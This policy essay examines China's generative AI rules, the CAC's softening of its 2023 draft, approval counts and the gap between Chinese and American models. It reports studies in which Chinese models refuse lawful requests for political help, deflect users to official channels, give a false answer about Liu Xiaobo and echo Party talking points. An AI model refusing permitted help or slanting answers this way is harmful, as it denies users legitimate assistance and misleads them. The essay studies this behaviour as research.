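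When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models whose accuracy the study measured. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were no worse than the American models, so the evidence for refusals is stronger than the evidence for false answers.

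The gap between the two groups shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just weaker or generally more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot show that the rules caused the refusals.

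In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They grouped the requests in sets that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Because the requests in each set were otherwise the same, general caution cannot explain the difference.

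The models also refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (53.7 percent) than requests to voice criticism of it (41.7 percent). This matches the fear of mobilisation that Arcesati and Chang described. It fits Brussee's framework less well, because a rally in support of the government ought to count as positive.

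The results in Chinese matter more than those in English for judging the Interim Measures, which protect the information environment of mainland China. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 42 points smaller than in English, although the preference for opinion over organising was just as strong. The gap was smaller partly because the models dodged requests more often in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. They did so in 23 percent of their Chinese answers and 2 percent of their English ones. Counting these answers as refusals reduces the difference between the languages but does not remove it.

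Refusals are a poor measure of the promotion of approved views, the other half of Brussee's argument. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to measure such promotion in late 2025 by counting how many Party talking points a model's answers agreed with. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

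The rules are probably not the only cause of such slants. Decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that every developer trains on, including developers in the United States. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. Chinese models show the pattern much more strongly, as one would expect if regulation added to the effect of the data, but no study has yet separated the two effects.

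Brussee did not anticipate that the controls would affect users outside China. He assured European readers in CHOICE that the rules applied only in China, where TikTok's owner could comply by adjusting its Chinese app, Douyin. Many Chinese companies now let anyone download their language models, and European developers who do so also get the results of the models' political training. In *Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative study with Swedish government funding, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that developers had built on Chinese ones. They found official Chinese framing in models from all ten, and it persisted in versions of DeepSeek's model that developers had altered to stop it refusing questions.

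## The rules as industrial policy

Content control explains why the CAC kept the ban on political content, but not why it dropped so much else from the April draft. In an August 2023 article for MERICS, Arcesati and Brussee argued that it did so because it had strayed into an international technology race, where it could not regulate as freely as before.

### Why the CAC gave way

The CAC had seldom used its powers in a field of such intense geopolitical competition, they wrote. When it drew up its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and Sheehan (2025). The arrival of ChatGPT ended that confidence.

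Chinese developers also had reason to worry about chips. Training a large model can take thousands of graphics processors, and the leading designer of these is Nvidia, an American company. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The April draft would have put heavy legal duties on an industry that the Chinese government badly wanted to succeed and that was already unsure of its chip supply. Arcesati and Brussee saw an "open contradiction" between the CAC's security-first approach and China's ambitions. They wrote that the agency had a "tough awakening" and had to back down.

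The export controls, the government's plans for AI, the experts' proposals and the two legal texts are all on record, but the causal link between them is an inference. Arcesati and Brussee connect the chip controls to the amendments with the words "as a result", but they cite no official who gave that reason. MERICS was more careful in a later policy brief, *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, writing that the CAC had "partly relaxed" the burden on developers, "likely" to support them amid geopolitical competition. It also saw the relaxation as a way to win companies over to a national effort in which they would pool computing power and technology.

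Singer and Sheehan agree about the pressure from abroad but put much more weight on the domestic economy. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, the property sector was in crisis, and protests against pandemic lockdowns late that year had made a recovery more urgent. In their account, scholars pressed the regulator by holding roundtables and publishing amendments, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The state's economic planner signed the final text directly after the CAC, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

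Some of their evidence comes too late to explain the CAC's decision. They cite youth unemployment of 21.3 percent, but that was the June 2023 figure, and the CAC had approved its text on 23 May. The figure could only have influenced the other agencies, which signed in July. The chip controls had also done little damage by then, because Chinese companies had built up stocks and Nvidia had designed new chips that complied with the limits. As Singer and Sheehan point out, nobody knew this in late 2022, and the fear of a shortage may have been enough.

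The CAC may also have had simpler reasons for relaxing the draft. Singer and Sheehan call its standard for accurate data and output "effectively impossible", and a regulator might drop an impossible rule whether or not its country is in a technology race. They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions. If so, officials could relax the rules without giving up much control.

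If competition was the main reason, the authorities should become stricter as Chinese companies catch up. Singer and Sheehan expect roughly this, because they think Beijing loosens controls when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. The evidence so far is mixed. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some of its employees reportedly had to surrender their passports, and in March regulators adopted new rules on labelling AI-generated content. But the CAC has also kept approving new services, at a faster rate.

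### The real economy

"Real economy" is Chinese officials' term for manufacturing and other productive sectors, as opposed to consumer internet platforms and finance. Arcesati and Brussee expected the CAC to stay wary of chatbots for ordinary internet users while central and local governments promoted AI in the sectors Xi Jinping cared about. Their main example was Pangu 3.0, a set of models Huawei launched in July 2023 for industrial problems such as detecting faults in rail freight carriages. They also mentioned drug discovery, communication in medicine, and courts that use AI to summarise and file documents.

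Other evidence also suggests that Beijing has this preference. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Arcesati and Creemers each commented on newly translated Chinese documents. Arcesati concluded from a vice minister's remarks and the report of a State Council meeting that Beijing saw AI's greatest promise in upgrading manufacturing. The government's annual work reports for 2024 and 2025 both included an "AI+ Initiative" to spread AI through manufacturing, medicine, education and other sectors, as Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) note in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a longer MERICS report.

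Arcesati and Brussee's claim that the Interim Measures "purposely exempt" such uses is harder to support. The exemption depends on whether the public can use a service, not on its sector, and the draft probably didn't cover non-public uses either. An agency mainly concerned with public opinion would have good reason to exempt non-public services even if it had no interest in helping industry.

The new articles on shared computing power and public data are better evidence of an industrial aim, although they commit the government to very little. Chang and colleagues found that the state gives its heaviest support to chips. The third phase of the national chip fund, announced in 2024, was worth 340 billion yuan. Language model developers can get vouchers from local governments, typically for 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. But even Shenzhen, the most generous city, caps the total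 at 500 million yuan a year. Light regulation is therefore a large part of what the state offers these developers.

### Zhang's stronger claim

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, argued that the government was trying to strengthen the industry. The CAC had approved eight companies' chatbots just two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and Zhang saw no reason to expect the agency to create unnecessary obstacles. Zhang thought Chinese firms might even have an advantage over American and European ones, because Chinese courts and agencies would probably be lenient, while Europe was preparing its AI Act and American companies were fighting lawsuits over copyright and privacy.

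In a longer article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang explains how a law that imposes many duties on companies could also help them. Chinese officials and judges adapt their enforcement to what the leadership seems to want, so businesses study new laws for signs of how the state will treat them. What the authorities delete from a draft can matter as much as what they keep. For example, the 2017 draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed provisions on data protection. The authorities removed most of them after technology companies lobbied against them, and Zhang thinks this signaled to investors that the state wanted the sector to grow.

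Investors needed a similar signal in 2023. Between 2020 and 2022 the government's crackdown on large technology companies had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, and the CAC's early moves on generative AI had made investors nervous again. Zhang reads the softened text as a sign that officials who favoured development had prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. This is also an inference, since Zhang writes only that the text "appears to be" a compromise after hard bargaining between agencies.

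Arcesati and Brussee described a censor that made concessions but stayed wary. Zhang describes a government that uses the law to promote an industry and gives the public little protection. Zhang's account better explains the articles that encourage innovation without requiring anything, but it explains the security assessment less well. Zhang writes that China was the only country to require a licence before such services launched, and lawyers cited in the longer article thought the assessment stricter than the usual ones for online services. In the CSIS commentary, Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University, ranked managing risk, especially risk to the regime, above promoting the industry. He regarded companies' responsibility for that risk as something they had to accept to do business.

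Zhang's comparison with other countries also shifted. In August 2023 Zhang told the news agency AFP that Chinese legislation fell between the strict European approach and the lenient American one, as Teng reported. Two months later, Zhang based the case for an advantage over American firms on lawsuits against those firms rather than on regulation. Zhang limited that advantage to the short term and warned that protecting large companies from accountability could eventually stifle innovation.

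### The forecasts and the record

Many observers had expected the rules to do real harm. On the day the draft came out, Meyer (2023) wrote in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* that it was hard to see how the rules would not "seriously hold back" companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime. Both companies' shares fell that day, as did Baidu's. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023) listed censorship and regulation alongside American chip controls as significant obstacles, although it said US pressure might eventually make Chinese companies stronger.

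MERICS analysts had doubts at first. In *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (The Diplomat, 2023), Arcesati and Chang wrote that it "remains to be seen how much longer Chinese AI will thrive" under a Party so concerned with information control. They noted that people often credited China's internet success to regulators who had tolerated early experiments, but that regulators had stepped in early on generative AI. By August, Arcesati and Brussee saw no apparent risk of "killing innovation". The obvious reason for the change is that the CAC had published a milder text in between. It is also hard to say that Meyer was wrong, since the rules he wrote about never took effect.

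Arcesati and Brussee supported their forecast by pointing to the Chinese internet companies that had prospered while helping the state with censorship. These companies are good evidence that censorship and commercial success are compatible. But censorship and regulation also shielded them from their main Western competitors in their home market, as Singer and Sheehan note. Their success may owe as much to this protection as to their skill in coping with the controls.

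The analysts wrote more about the burden once the rules were in force. In the CSIS commentary, Arcesati described an industry "grappling with cumbersome regulatory obligations", which were turning into detailed technical standards. In MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* (September 2024), Chang blamed "heavy" regulatory requirements for China's late start. But Chang also found that many Chinese models were competitive on global leaderboards, especially in Chinese, and considered American restrictions on hardware and software the greater threat to further progress.

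Chang's explanation of the late start is only partly convincing. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the CAC approved it at the end of August, so waiting for approval may have delayed the public release by up to five months. The Interim Measures cannot explain why OpenAI was first or why ERNIE Bot made a poor impression in March, because even the draft did not exist at that point.

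Approvals have since become routine. If a company's app merely calls a model that has already been through the CAC's filing process, the company only has to register the app with a local office.

| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 | – | Chang |
| End of 2023 | 64 | – | Singer and Sheehan |
| September 2024 | 117 | – | Chang |
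| End of 2024 | 302 | – | Singer and Sheehan |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 | CEIAS |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

The figure for the end of 2024 is the sum of 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and Chang's 117 may have been out of date when the article appeared. The June 2026 figures come from a Chinese business news report, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The agency added 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. These totals are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed. The agency's notice gives no figures for rejections or waiting times, which would better measure the burden.

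Chinese models have become more numerous and much better. In March 2025, five of them ranked among the top 20 on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare anonymous answers, and DeepSeek-R1 came sixth, according to Chang and colleagues. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, the trade site ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

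The gap looks larger when measured in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Both kinds of estimate can be right, because a model can score almost as well as its rivals on a test and still need months to match them on harder work. China's number of strong developers is also an advantage. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

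Arcesati and Brussee were right that the rules would not kill innovation, and many people use Chinese models. According to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary from June, Chinese open models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 155 million weekly users and led the Chinese market, though ChatGPT remained far ahead among consumers worldwide.

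### Chips, and costs that are hard to see

However, that forecast was easy to beat. An industry can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have under lighter rules. Chinese developers also had advantages that could have offset the burden of regulation. Chang and colleagues list ample private funding, a large pool of talent and access to open models from abroad, above all Meta's Llama series. They add that Chinese models faced no competition at home from the leading Western ones, which the authorities had quickly banned. Censorship therefore both burdened and protected Chinese developers, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

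Chips are the main rival explanation for whatever gap remains. Ahmed blames export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chang and colleagues also name limited access to advanced chips as a vulnerability, and add that China might lose its place in the global open-source community. Their most telling example is about running models rather than training them. When testers compared platforms offering DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, many responded slowly or cut their answers short, and two American companies performed best. But up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity reportedly stood unused, so hardware was not the whole problem.

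The pattern of strengths and weaknesses also suggests that content rules are not the main cause of the gap. Rules about political speech should hurt chatbots most in ordinary conversation. Yet Huxiu judged that Chinese models had nearly caught up in everyday Chinese conversation and were weaker at programming tasks that run for hours and at using several software tools together, where politics rarely comes up. It attributed the American lead to training on real work inside commercial products, data from users around the world and more complete product ranges. A Chinese publication is not free to blame censorship, so the absence of censorship from Huxiu's explanation proves little, but its breakdown by task is still useful. The gap may be closing even in programming, because a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for such tasks in 2026.

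Some drawbacks of the rules would not show up in any ranking. Companies spend money on filters and test questions that they could have spent on research, and these fixed costs are harder on small firms than on those with the "deep pockets" that Zhang expected to absorb them. DeepSeek was a little-known start-up before its success, so the costs did not keep every newcomer out, but nobody has counted the firms that gave up or never tried. China's wider censorship adds to the burden by blocking Hugging Face, where many foreigners download Chinese models and Chinese developers benefit from working with others.

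The rules may also cause Chinese companies to lose customers abroad. Huxiu expected it to take two to four years before businesses around the world steadily used Chinese models, and named trust and geopolitical compliance as the main obstacles. Foreign customers distrust the models for several reasons, including worries about data and security. Political training is another, and Chinese companies cannot easily remove it while they must satisfy the CAC at home.
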